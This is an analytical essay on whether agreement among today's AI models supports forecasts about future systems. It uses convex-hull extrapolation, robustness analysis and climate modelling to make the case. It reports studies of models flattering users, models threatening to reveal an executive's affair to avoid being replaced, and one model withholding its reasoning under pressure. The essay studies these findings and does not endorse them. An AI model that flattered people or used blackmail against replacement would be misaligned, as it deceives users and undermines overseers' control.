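# What agreement among present AI systems shows about future ones

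## The argument and its premises

Researchers who study artificial intelligence often run the same test on many AI models and find the same thing in all of them. They tend to treat such a result as evidence about other models too. If models of different sizes, from competing companies, all behave alike, it seems likely that later models will as well. People reason from observed cases to unobserved ones all the time, but here the unobserved cases do not exist yet, and the people who will build them are trying hard to make them different from earlier models.

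One argument against the bet is that agreement among present AI systems supports claims only about the kinds of system that researchers have already sampled. Extending those claims to systems built by new methods, or at a much larger scale, requires extrapolation that the agreement alone does not justify.

### Models and how developers make them

A model is one trained AI system. Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is set by a number called a weight, or parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that an algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them during training when the network makes mistakes.

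A model's architecture specifies which units its network has and how they connect. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of an input that matter most for interpreting it. Scale means size, measured in weights, training data or compute (the amount of calculation used in training). The training method is the procedure that sets the weights, and it currently has several stages. In pretraining, the network learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller body of material suited to a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. A network trained this way mainly on text is a large language model, and most of the evidence about agreement concerns such models.

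*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) identified a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. The training method belongs on the list too, since two networks that match on everything else can behave differently if developers reward them for different things. Design space is the set of all AI systems that somebody could build, described by the choices that distinguish them. The sampled region is the part of design space covered by the models that researchers have tested for a given finding.

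### Ten models that flatter

Models agree on a finding when all or nearly all of them show the same property under the same test. For example, researchers might give ten models from several developers messages in which a user describes having treated somebody badly. They might find that all ten show flattery, meaning that they side with the user more often than human readers do.

The example is realistic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) covers 11 publicly available models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Across a wide range of problematic actions, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% of the time on average. They also endorsed too many of the people whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong.

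Real results are seldom unanimous, and whether models agree can depend on how the property is worded. *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers by putting each in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model could read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In 100 runs per model, 15 of the 16 threatened at least once to expose him. Only 12 did so in more than half of their runs, and the rates ranged from about zero (Meta's Llama 4 Maverick) to 96%. The models therefore very nearly agree on "sometimes blackmails" but not on "usually blackmails", and a forecast about later systems can claim no more than the wording that the models agree on.

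Agreement also depends on the test. Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly revised their prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and did not look for scenarios in which other companies' models would misbehave and Claude would not. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran new scenarios on newer models from six developers and found that behaviour differed sharply between models. They cautioned that a low rate of misbehaviour may only mean that nobody had yet found the version of the scenario that would make that model misbehave.

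### The eleventh model and the unbuilt one

Given the ten results, most people would bet that an eleventh model of the same sort, another transformer with similar pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, flatters. The bet is reasonable, but it still needs some argument. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, warns that findings in OpenAI's GPT-4 do not automatically extend to Meta's LLaMA or to Claude, because differences in architecture and training can produce systems that seem similar but work differently inside.

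*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) contains an example of agreement among some models failing to predict how another behaves. It compares one leading model from each of six developers on identical questions, with prompts that steered the model under pressure. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld its reasoning on 99 of 100 steered questions, while the other five models did this zero times in 500. Anyone who had tested only those five would have found perfect agreement and been wrong to expect the same from GPT-5.

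Even near-identical models agree on some properties and differ on others. Trott examined Pythia, a family of small research models, using nine versions at each of four sizes. Versions of the same size differ only in their random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. He tracked a type of component that directs attention to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). Across sizes and seeds, it tended to emerge at about the same point in training, after the model had processed roughly 2 billion tokens. Its location in the network varied much more, even between versions of the same size. Someone using these results to predict another version would have been more accurate about when the component emerged than where.

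If developers train a future system by a method nobody has invented yet, predicting whether it will flatter requires knowing why the ten models do. Perhaps they flatter because human raters rewarded agreeable answers during reinforcement learning, in which case a method without human raters may produce a system that does not flatter. Or perhaps any system that serves people will learn that people like to hear they were right, in which case the new system will flatter too. Either explanation would account for the ten results.

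### The argument

It can now go into numbered form.

1. Researchers observe agreement in a sample of models.
2. The sample covers one region of design space.
3. The future systems of interest may lie outside that region.
4. Agreement supports claims about systems outside the region only with the help of a linking assumption, meaning a further premise that connects those systems with the ones in the sample.

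Therefore agreement alone supports claims only about the region.

Premise 1 is just the finding. Premise 2 is hard to dispute for language models, since so many use the transformer architecture and go through the same stages of training. Trott adds that available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because research and commercial interests determined which ones exist. He compares this to cognitive science, which long drew conclusions about people in general from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

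Premise 3 is worded only as a "may". People dispute how different future systems will be, but training has already changed within a short time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers had done little heavy reinforcement learning on tasks that involve pursuing goals in the world over long periods, such as running a company. He considers such training the most likely source of serious trouble. If he is right, the models tested so far have had little of the training that matters most.

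The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The universal hypothesis is that every system of the relevant kind flatters, including future ones. The regional hypothesis is that flattery holds throughout the sampled region but need not hold beyond it. Both predict that all ten sampled systems flatter, so neither these ten results nor more from inside the region can help decide between the hypotheses.

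Someone who wants to resist the conclusion therefore has two sensible options. One is to deny premise 3 in the case at hand by showing that the future system will resemble the sampled ones in the relevant ways. The other is to accept the argument, then state and defend the linking assumption it requires.

### Not enough evidence, or none

The conclusion can be read weakly, as saying that agreement is not enough to establish a claim about systems outside the region, or strongly, as saying that agreement is no evidence at all about such systems. The two readings are easy to confuse, and they need different defences.

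The weak reading needs only a believable regional hypothesis, which is a specific account according to which the ten models flatter and the new system does not. The story about human raters is enough. Someone defending the weak reading does not have to think the story is true, or even likely, as long as nobody can dismiss it.

The strong reading is much harder to defend. Its defender has to show that the ten results leave the probability that the new system flatters exactly where it was before the tests. Before the tests, flattery might have been a quirk of one company's training, which would give no reason to expect it elsewhere. Agreement across several developers makes that much less likely, so it should at least slightly raise the probability that the new system flatters. Anthropic's researchers reasoned this way about blackmail, which might be an aberration in one model but looks "more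 systematic" when several models do it. To deny even a slight rise, the defender must claim that nothing that causes present models' behaviour has any bearing on systems outside the region. That sweeping claim about systems nobody has built needs as much support as the claim it opposes.

The closest thing to a published strong reading is a December 2023 essay, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as broadly capable as a human, and alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. The essay distinguishes the systems that current training methods produce from the systems people fear, which would model the world and plan in it as humans do. It points out that nobody would study the hand-written computer opponents in video games of the 2000s and claim to have learned which algorithms a language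 model runs. It therefore places the burden of proof on those who think the two classes of system overlap. The essay also describes how researchers could be misled in practice. They establish that present models are safe and treat the question as settled, then later remove some limitation of the architecture without noticing that the safety result depended on it.

The title makes a strong claim, but the essay's examples mostly support a weaker one, that findings about language models need not carry over to future systems. A reviewer, whose comments are printed below the essay, accepts the weaker claim but calls the rest "really unfair", because present systems achieve so much that they very likely capture some of the key algorithmic capabilities of the human brain. If so, they have something in common with any future system that shares those capabilities, and evidence about one is some evidence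 about the other. The reviewer has the stronger argument. The reviewer also gives a real example of premise 4: the theories that predicted catastrophe from advanced AI also predict roughly the level of alignment that researchers see now, so good behaviour in current models does little to refute them.

### Reassuring findings and alarming ones

The weak reading counts against both optimists and pessimists. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025. His main measure was automated auditing, in which one AI tries to draw a model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. Findings like this influence people's forecasts. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and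 Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His hopes for using weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones rest partly on finding current models more aligned than he had expected. Leike is more careful about drawing conclusions about future models from present ones. He describes the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

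The 2025 blackmail evaluation found near-agreement among sixteen models on a harmful behaviour, and Anthropic warned of plausible risks as models take on more autonomous roles. Anthropic then changed its training. Its 2026 paper *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on that evaluation, with no blackmail. Anthropic now thinks that the behaviour came largely from pretraining, and that the training that followed, which at the time consisted mostly of chat without tools, had failed to discourage it. Anyone who took the 2025 agreement as a forecast for all later models would have been wrong about these Claude models. The newer result is reassuring, but Anthropic says it remains to be seen whether the methods behind it will continue to scale.

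A single alarming finding, such as a model that blackmails, shows that the behavior is possible, whereas no number of well-behaved models shows that it is impossible. But predicting that later systems will behave this way still requires an assumption linking present systems to later ones, just as predicting that they won't does.

Four linking assumptions are the main candidates:

- Present and future systems belong to a common population, so that one may treat the next case like the earlier ones.
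- The property follows a trend across the models tested so far, and the trend continues beyond the largest of them.
- The property has a cause in present models that future systems will share.
- Some theorem or general tendency makes the property hold for any sufficiently capable system, however its developers build it.

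## Design space and the meaning of interpolation

We have to choose coordinates for describing models before we can say whether a future system lies outside the sampled region.

Trott identifies a model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. This list, with the training method added, is a starting point, but each item includes many choices. Architecture includes the numbers of layers and weights, and data includes the amount and variety of text. A coordinate is one of these choices written as a number. A choice between kinds, such as whether the model is a transformer, can be written as 0 or 1.

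Nobody has a complete list of AI systems to sample at random, as a pollster can sample from a list of a country's adults. Trott thinks the field also lacks clear principles for deciding what would count as a representative sample of language models. Developers tend to copy what worked last time, so the tested models probably cluster in a few parts of design space and leave most of it empty. Even the gaps close to existing models are hard to fill, since most developers do not release versions trained with different random seeds or snapshots from partway through training. Pythia and OLMo 2, another family of open research models, are exceptions.

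The number of models in a study is therefore a poor measure of how much of the design space the study covers. A hundred fine-tuned copies of one base model may cover less of it than five models that differ in architecture, data and training method.

### Inside or outside

A made-up example with two coordinates shows what "inside the region" could mean. The first coordinate is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so 23 stands for 10²³ arithmetic operations and 24 for ten times as many. The second is the share of that compute used for reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested four models, at (23, 0), (24, 0), (25, 0.05) and (26, 0.3), so the two larger models also had more reinforcement learning. Three other systems are untested, at (25, 0.1), (24, 0.3) and (27, 0.3).

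The simplest test is whether each coordinate falls within the range of the tested models, which here is 23 to 26 for compute and 0 to 0.3 for the share. The systems at (25, 0.1) and (24, 0.3) pass. The one at (27, 0.3) fails because it uses ten times as much compute as the largest tested model.

A stricter test uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the tested points. With two coordinates, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them. A system lies in the hull exactly when its position is a weighted average of the tested positions, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The point (25, 0.1) is in the hull because it is the average of (23, 0), (25, 0.05) and (26, 0.3) with weights 1/9, 2/3 and 2/9. The point (24, 0.3) is outside it. Only one tested model has a share as high as 0.3, so an average of 0.3 has to put all its weight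 on that model, whose compute is 26. A small model with heavy reinforcement learning is therefore a new combination, even though its size and share are each within the tested range.

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, applied the hull test to political science, where scholars use data on countries to answer "what if" questions. They asked, for example, what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 with everything else unchanged. The data contained plenty of autocracies but none enough like Canada in other respects, so the question fell outside the hull. The same question about Poland in 1990 fell inside. They then switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, and only 28.4% of the 5,814 resulting cases fell inside. Political scientists had been studying the effects of such changes for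 at least half a century, mostly without discussing how often they were extrapolating.

King and Zeng also measure how near a case is to the data. For each coordinate, they divide the gap between two points by the coordinate's range, then average the results. Between (25, 0.1) and the tested model at (25, 0.05), the gap in compute is zero and the gap in share is a sixth of its range, so the distance is 0.08. As a rule of thumb, they count a data point as near if it is closer than roughly the average distance between pairs of data points, which was about 0.12 in their own data.

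| Untested system | Each coordinate in range? | In the hull? | Distance to nearest tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (25, 0.1) | yes | yes | 0.08 |
| (24, 0.3) | yes | no | 0.33 |
| (27, 0.3) | no | no | 0.17 |

The tests can disagree. The system at (27, 0.3) fails the range test but is closer to a tested model than the system at (24, 0.3), which passes. It is even closer than some systems inside the hull, such as one at (25, 0.18), which is 0.22 from its nearest tested model. King and Zeng recommend using distance alongside the hull because the middle of a hull can be empty.

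### Why it matters which side a system is on

Suppose four models are tested on cases where the user is in the wrong. In order of size, they side with the user 60%, 60%, 55% and 30% of the time, while human readers do so 20% of the time. All four models side with the user more often than the human readers do, so they agree in being flattering.

Two formulas fit these four rates perfectly. One starts at 60% and subtracts one percentage point for every percentage point of compute spent on reinforcement learning. The other is a curve in compute alone. For (25, 0.1), inside the hull, they predict 50% and 55%, respectively. For (24, 0.3), they predict 30% and 60%. For (27, 0.3), the reinforcement-learning formula predicts 30%, while the compute curve predicts 5%, which is below the human rate, if it falls as far over the next step as it did over the last one. Four agreeing models and two perfect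 fits therefore don't establish whether the larger system flatters at all.

King and Zeng call this model dependence, where "model" means a statistical model, a formula fitted to data. They prove that the room for it grows with distance. Let *g₁* and *g₂* be two formulas, *x* the untested case and *c* the centre of the data. The proof assumes that the formulas give about the same answer at *c*, and that neither can change by more than a fixed amount, *L₁* or *L₂*, per unit of distance. Starting together at *c*, the two can then drift apart by at most the sum of what each can change on the way to *x*:

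|*g₁*(*x*) − *g₂*(*x*)| ≤ (*L₁* + *L₂*) × |*x* − *c*|

The proof sets only an upper limit on how much two formulas can disagree, so they may still agree far from the data, but the data do not require them to. Choosing the formula that fits better does not help, because there are no data that far out to test it on. The proof concerns distance from the data, and the hull is relevant only because cases outside it are generally farther away.

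In a later response, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng defend their tests for the usual situation, in which a researcher is unsure which formula is right and whether it applies to new cases. A researcher who knew the right formula, and knew that it held everywhere, could use it at any distance from the data. That knowledge would be a linking assumption of the kind premise 4 requires.

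### With enough coordinates, everything is outside

Real AI systems differ in far more than two ways, which is a problem for the hull test. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 coordinates, a new point almost never lies in the hull of the existing ones. They asked whether a new image lies in the hull of the images a network trained on, with each pixel as a coordinate, but the same geometry applies to AI systems.

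"Interpolation" also has a separate meaning in machine learning. Researchers say that a network is in the "interpolation regime" when it fits its training data with zero error. Such a network could lie anywhere in design space, because the term describes how it fits its own training examples, not where it sits among other networks.

Their argument uses a theorem they credit to Bárány and Füredi. If *N* points are drawn at random from a ball in *d* dimensions, and *N* is less than 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, the chance that one more random point falls in their hull approaches zero as *d* grows. The threshold is about 26,000 points in 40 dimensions and about 11 trillion in 100. The theorem describes a limit, so these numbers are only rough guides.

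Balestriero and colleagues also state the converse, that above the threshold the chance approaches one, but this is too strong. Somewhat above the threshold, at least one of the points will probably lie in the hull of the rest, but with thousands of points, the chance for any particular one can still be tiny. The number of points needed is larger still, which makes the objection stronger.

No study of AI models has a sample anywhere near that size. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when there are more coordinates than data points, the hull is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a new point will almost never land on it. The sixteen models in Anthropic's blackmail study form such a hull whenever they are described by more than sixteen coordinates.

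Experiments on images show that the share of test images inside the hull of the training images falls quickly as the number of coordinates grows. Balestriero and colleagues described photographs by the internal activity of a trained network and picked some of its coordinates at random. With 10 coordinates, 90% of the test photographs fell in the hull of a million training photographs. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that, for a smaller set of images, every test image was outside the hull even in the 64 coordinates of a network's last internal layers.

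This seems to defeat the argument about agreement when applied to design space. If we describe models in full detail, the sampled region contains almost nothing except the models already tested. Even a prediction about an eleventh model built just like the previous ten would count as extrapolation, and an argument that ruled out that prediction would also rule out nearly all scientific inference.

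Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that being outside the hull is no sign that a prediction will fail, since networks classify new images well even though those images lie outside it. This argument is weaker for future AI systems. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, which is a good reason to expect success whatever the hull looks like, but nobody can say that a system made by a method that does not exist yet comes from the same source as present systems.

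One fix is to enlarge the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), which concerns formulas learned from data and then used in optimisation, describes adding a margin around the hull, because the plain hull may be too strict in high dimensions. But somebody has to choose the margin's width. In the two-coordinate example, choosing one wide enough to include (27, 0.3) requires an assumption about how much difference ten times more compute makes.

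### Counting only the coordinates that matter

A better reply is that most coordinates are irrelevant to any given property. If the rate of flattery depends only on compute and reinforcement learning, two models that match on both will flatter equally often, even if their random seeds and numbers of layers differ. We can then drop the other coordinates and draw the hull in two dimensions, where the hull of a few well-spread models covers a fair amount of the space. The eleventh model then falls inside it, as common sense suggests.

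Some evidence for this reply comes from work on images. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. He then used a second network to compress the activity of the 128 units in the last layer before each network's answer into a few numbers, and to rebuild the activity from them. Four or eight numbers were enough for the original network to classify images about as accurately from the rebuilt activity as from the real activity. When described by these numbers, most test images lay in the hull of the training images.

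Balestriero and colleagues had expected a reply like this. They showed that even data lying along a single line can have the problem if the line bends through many dimensions, because the problem depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data. Bonnasse-Gahot uses a simple example to show how both sides can be right. He places test points on a straight line between two training points, inside their hull. When he plots the same points by how strongly two neurons respond to them, the line becomes a curve and every test point falls outside the hull.

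Design space has the same feature. In the two-coordinate example, (25, 0.1) is inside the hull when compute is on a scale of powers of ten but outside it on a scale of plain operations, even though the models are the same. On the plain scale, the largest model is far from the others, and at 10²⁵ operations the hull reaches up only to a share of 0.05. The right scale depends on whether flattery responds to multiples of compute or to absolute amounts, which can't be determined from the hull.

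A convenient choice of description can therefore make extrapolation look like interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues used eight standard methods to plot the corners of a many-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but in the plots many appeared to be inside it. Bonnasse-Gahot at least checked that his description, which used few dimensions, kept the information the network needed to classify images. A similar check for AI models would test whether a few coordinates predict the property in models left out of the analysis.

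Bonnasse-Gahot also found that, even in the compressed description, nearness to the training images predicted accuracy better than membership of the hull did. If that carries over to AI models, a forecaster should worry less about whether a future system falls inside the hull than about how closely it resembles a system already tested.

The best-known evidence on how few coordinates might be needed to describe AI models comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which covered areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which looks for the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, close to an overall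 average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%. The researchers then used these combinations for forecasting, in the manner of scaling laws (formulas that relate performance to scale).

The result is striking, given how differently developers had trained some of the models. But the dimensions describe scores, and models built in very different ways can get the same scores, so the finding does not show that three design choices determine how a model behaves. Eight benchmarks also could not have revealed more than eight dimensions. Most of the benchmarks measure ability, so models might differ in their willingness to flatter or blackmail in ways that none of them detects.

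The sample also cannot show what reinforcement learning does, and this limit matters more for forecasts. To keep the analysis simple, Ruan and colleagues used only base models, which have been through pretraining and nothing else, so none of the compute used to train the 77 models went to reinforcement learning. A separate analysis of models with further training, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave similar results.

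### A coordinate on which every earlier model is zero

New methods often create this situation. Suppose developers invent a training method called X, so that describing the new systems takes a third coordinate, the share of compute used for X. The four tested models become (23, 0, 0), (24, 0, 0), (25, 0.05, 0) and (26, 0.3, 0). Any weighted average of them has a third coordinate of zero, so a system that uses even 1% of its compute for X is outside the hull, however many models without X researchers had tested. King and Zeng's distance is undefined here, because it divides by the range of each coordinate and the third coordinate's range is zero. We can't tell from the old models whether 1% is a small step or an enormous one.

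This supports the argument about agreement less strongly than it seems to, because new coordinates are easy to find. Every model has something that no earlier model had, if only its name, and a new name is no reason to expect a model to flatter less. To show that a system is outside the region in a sense that matters, one has to show that the new coordinate could plausibly affect the property.

King and Zeng say that their tests hold only for a given choice of variables. If that choice leaves out a variable that matters, a system may appear to be inside the region covered by the data when it is not. Including variables that do not belong may lead one to conclude, wrongly, that a question calls for extrapolation.

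Choosing coordinates requires some theory of what causes the property. Suppose every tested model was trained with human ratings. Someone who thinks that models flatter because human raters reward it will include the share of training that uses human ratings as a coordinate, which puts a future system trained without them outside the tested range. Someone who thinks that any system serving people learns to flatter will leave that coordinate out, and the same system may fall inside. So anyone who says that a future system lies outside the evidence has to give some reason to think that the difference matters, just as anyone who says that it lies inside has to give some reason to think that it doesn't. Giving a reason that the difference matters is easier on the weak reading of the argument, which requires only a believable story.

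Experiments can help with the choice of coordinates. The cleanest ones change one thing and hold the rest fixed, as Trott does when he compares Pythia seeds. He argues that the field needs more open models trained under controlled conditions for such work. Disagreement between models is also informative. Of six models, only GPT-5 withheld its reasoning under pressure, though it was presumably close to the other five on any short list of coordinates, such as size, architecture and stages of training. This suggests that something missing from the list matters, and researchers discovered the difference only because they had tested GPT-5.

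## What agreement among models confirms

Researchers in other fields were arguing about the value of agreement long before language models existed. Ecologists, economists and climate scientists often describe one system with several different sets of equations, and they tend to trust a result more when every set produces it. Varying the models or methods to check whether a result still holds is called robustness analysis.

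The modern discussion began with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, by the ecologist Levins (1966). Every mathematical model of a population simplifies, and so is false in some respect. Levins therefore proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If the models all lead to similar results, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

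The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that scientists in general rely on finding the same thing by several independent routes. In 2006 another philosopher, Michael Weisberg, described robustness analysis as a procedure in which researchers find a result that several models share, look for a structure those models have in common, and infer that the structure produces the result. He thought that if the models are varied enough, the world very likely contains a matching causal structure.

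Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that checking whether models agree does not involve looking at any data. If several sets of equations give the same answer, we have learned something about the equations, but the answer could come from a mistake they all share. If researchers know that one of their models is true, then any result all the models share must also be true, but researchers are hardly ever in that position.

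Levins replied that data enter earlier, because ecologists have observations supporting the shared assumption and many of the varying ones. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd thinks the two sides were addressing different questions. According to her paper *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015), Orzack and Sober were asking whether agreement supports a prediction, while Levins was describing the evidence for the models' assumptions.

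### Climate simulations that agree

The dispute is most developed in climate science, where people need forecasts decades before anyone can check them. Research centres run many climate models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land, and these models often agree about some future change.

In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) considered three things that agreement among climate models might show: that the prediction is likely to be true, that scientists should be significantly more confident in it, or that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure, meaning less likely to fail if one of their assumptions turns out to be wrong. She concluded that none of the three follows from agreement among today's models, at least by the arguments she examined. The simulations leave out some of the same processes and simplify others in the same way, so when one is inaccurate,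 another is more likely to be inaccurate too. Her claim is that nobody knows how much each simulation's results are worth as evidence about the distant future, not that each simulation is misleading.

Lloyd defends a different kind of robustness. In her example, researchers used 14 climate models to run 58 simulations of the twentieth century. The simulations differed in how they handled things like clouds, but all of them included greenhouse gases, and their average closely matched the observed warming of about 0.8°C. Another 19 simulations, run on five models, included only natural causes such as volcanic eruptions. These came out too cool even though they also agreed with one another, so agreement alone could not have shown which group to trust.

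Lloyd says the first group deserves trust because its members share what she calls a causal core, here the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat. Laboratory experiments going back to the mid-nineteenth century independently support this core, and it keeps producing correct results when researchers combine it with different treatments of clouds and oceans, which have evidence of their own. Confidence in the shared results therefore rests on confidence in the core. Lloyd mainly wants to explain past warming, and she warns that a good explanation can be a poor predictor. Exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles, for example, but most people who are exposed do not fall ill.

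If Lloyd is right, the fact that ten models flatter users is much more informative once we know what causes the flattery. The forecast would then depend on whether that cause is still present in later systems.

### Putting a number on agreement

Parker and most other philosophers who discuss climate models think agreement among the models is weak evidence because the models aren't independent. Dethier (2024), in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, disagrees with this explanation and uses a formula from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold to show why.

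Evidence favours one hypothesis over another when it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. To update, we multiply the odds we gave the two hypotheses beforehand by this ratio. Let *E* be the whole set of results, *e₁* to *eₙ* the individual results, and *h₁* and *h₂* the hypotheses. Write *rᵢ* for the likelihood ratio of a single result, P(*eᵢ* | *h₁*) / P(*eᵢ* | *h₂*). Then:

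P(*E* | *h₁*) / P(*E* | *h₂*) = S(*E*, *h₁*) / S(*E*, *h₂*) × *r₁* × *r₂* × … × *rₙ*

The S terms measure similarity. S(*E*, *h*) is the probability of getting all the results together if *h* is true, divided by what that probability would be if the results were independent. Suppose each of two models has a 1/2 chance of flattering if *h* is true. If the results are independent, both models flatter with probability 1/4, and S is 1. If the second model is a copy of the first, both flatter with probability 1/2, and S is 2.

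If the results would cluster just as much under either hypothesis, the S terms cancel, however closely related the models are. Dependence weakens the case for *h₁* only when *h₂* better explains why the results cluster. Dethier thinks this happens less often than people suppose, and he gives a deliberately pessimistic example in which ten climate models all indicate that some hypothesis is true. Each model's result is weak evidence, only 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The negation of the hypothesis also explains the clustering five times as well as the hypothesis does. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5¹⁰ divided by 5, or about 12, so someone who started at even odds should now be about 92% confident in the hypothesis.

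Agreement among models can be strong evidence for a hypothesis over its negation, even when the models are weak and closely related. It would fail to be only if some of the models did worse than a coin flip, or if the group were much more likely to agree on falsehoods than on truths. Dethier sees no general reason to think either is true of climate models.

However, agreement among models cannot help us choose between overlapping hypotheses. Suppose every simulation puts the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Every simulation then also puts it between 1°C and 5°C, so their agreement is no reason to prefer either range. Dethier thinks most open questions in climate science have this form, which is why agreement helps so little with them.

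The universal and regional hypotheses about flattery overlap in the same way, which is why ten flattering models fit both. Adding to the regional hypothesis that some systems outside the region do not flatter makes the two incompatible, but the ten results still don't favor either one. Each result is certain under both hypotheses, so every *r* equals 1, the S terms equal 1, and the likelihood ratio is 1. It would still be 1 with ten thousand such results.

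Dethier advises using the spread of the results as well as their agreement, which is good advice for AI too. If flattery falls steadily among the ten models as developers use more reinforcement learning, all ten may still count as flattering, but the fall is a hint that models trained with enough reinforcement learning might not flatter.

### Eliminating rival explanations

In 2018 the philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed an account of varied evidence that does not require independence. In it, varied evidence adds support when a new result rules out an explanation that the earlier results had left open.

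*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) sets out the standard example, Brownian motion, in detail. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen granules jiggling in water. Some suggested that pollen has a sexual drive. Einstein later explained that water molecules were knocking the granules about. Both explanations would account for moving pollen, but only Einstein's leads us to expect the same motion in inorganic particles. When experimenters saw inorganic particles jiggle as well, this ruled out the sexual-drive explanation, which testing another thousand kinds of pollen would not have done.

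The same reasoning shows which models are worth testing for flattery. If a second company's model also flatters, that is evidence against the idea that flattery is a quirk of the first company's training. But if human raters helped train all the models tested so far, finding flattery in another model trained with human raters does not help rule out the explanation that raters reward it. A model that flatters even though no human rater influenced its training would be evidence against that explanation.

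Schupbach thought his account worked equally well for simulations, but Harris argues that in most important cases it does not. An experimenter who sees particles jiggle observes the world, whereas a modeller who sees several simulated epidemics end observes what happens in simulations. The fact that a policy would end a real epidemic explains why it ends the simulated ones only if we add that the simulations track reality. So the hypothesis under test has to be both that the policy works and that all the simulations are reliable guides to whether it does.

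Harris then considers two simulations that make incompatible assumptions about the real system. If the difference matters, at most one of them can be reliable for the right reasons, so the hypothesis that both are is false from the start. If it does not matter, the two were bound to give the same answer, and the second run eliminates nothing. She compares this to questioning people about a murder. In one room, at most one person saw it. In another, either everyone saw it or no one did, and they have all promised to give the same answer. Questioning more people in the second room is useless. In the first room it helps, because the real witness is then more likely to be among those who named the suspect. This benefit depends on how well the questioning covers the possible witnesses and has nothing to do with explaining why they agree.

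Harris's criticism does not apply to tests of AI systems. A climate model represents the Earth, and all climate models can misrepresent it at once. Ten flattering language models are earlier members of the same broad kind as a future AI system, not representations of it. Their flattery is a fact about the world, just as the motion of the pollen was, so Orzack and Sober's complaint that nobody has looked at any data does not apply either.

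The AI case is also worse than the climate case because present AI systems are not attempts to copy future ones, and developers may deliberately build future ones differently. Climate models simulate a fixed target, the Earth, so improving them can bring them closer to it. Better tests of present AI systems improve our knowledge of those systems, but do not make them any more like a future system trained in another way.

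### Ten models are fewer than ten tests

Measurements of shared errors suggest that ten models from different companies do not amount to ten separate tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers of more than 350 language models. One of its datasets holds the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In another dataset, from a leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten choices per question, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

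Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors, which partly explains the overlap. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and architectures. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong. If accuracy keeps rising, agreement among ten future models may count as fewer separate tests than agreement among ten present ones.

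Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this kind of overlap into a count. He had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of models and *φ* the average correlation:

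effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

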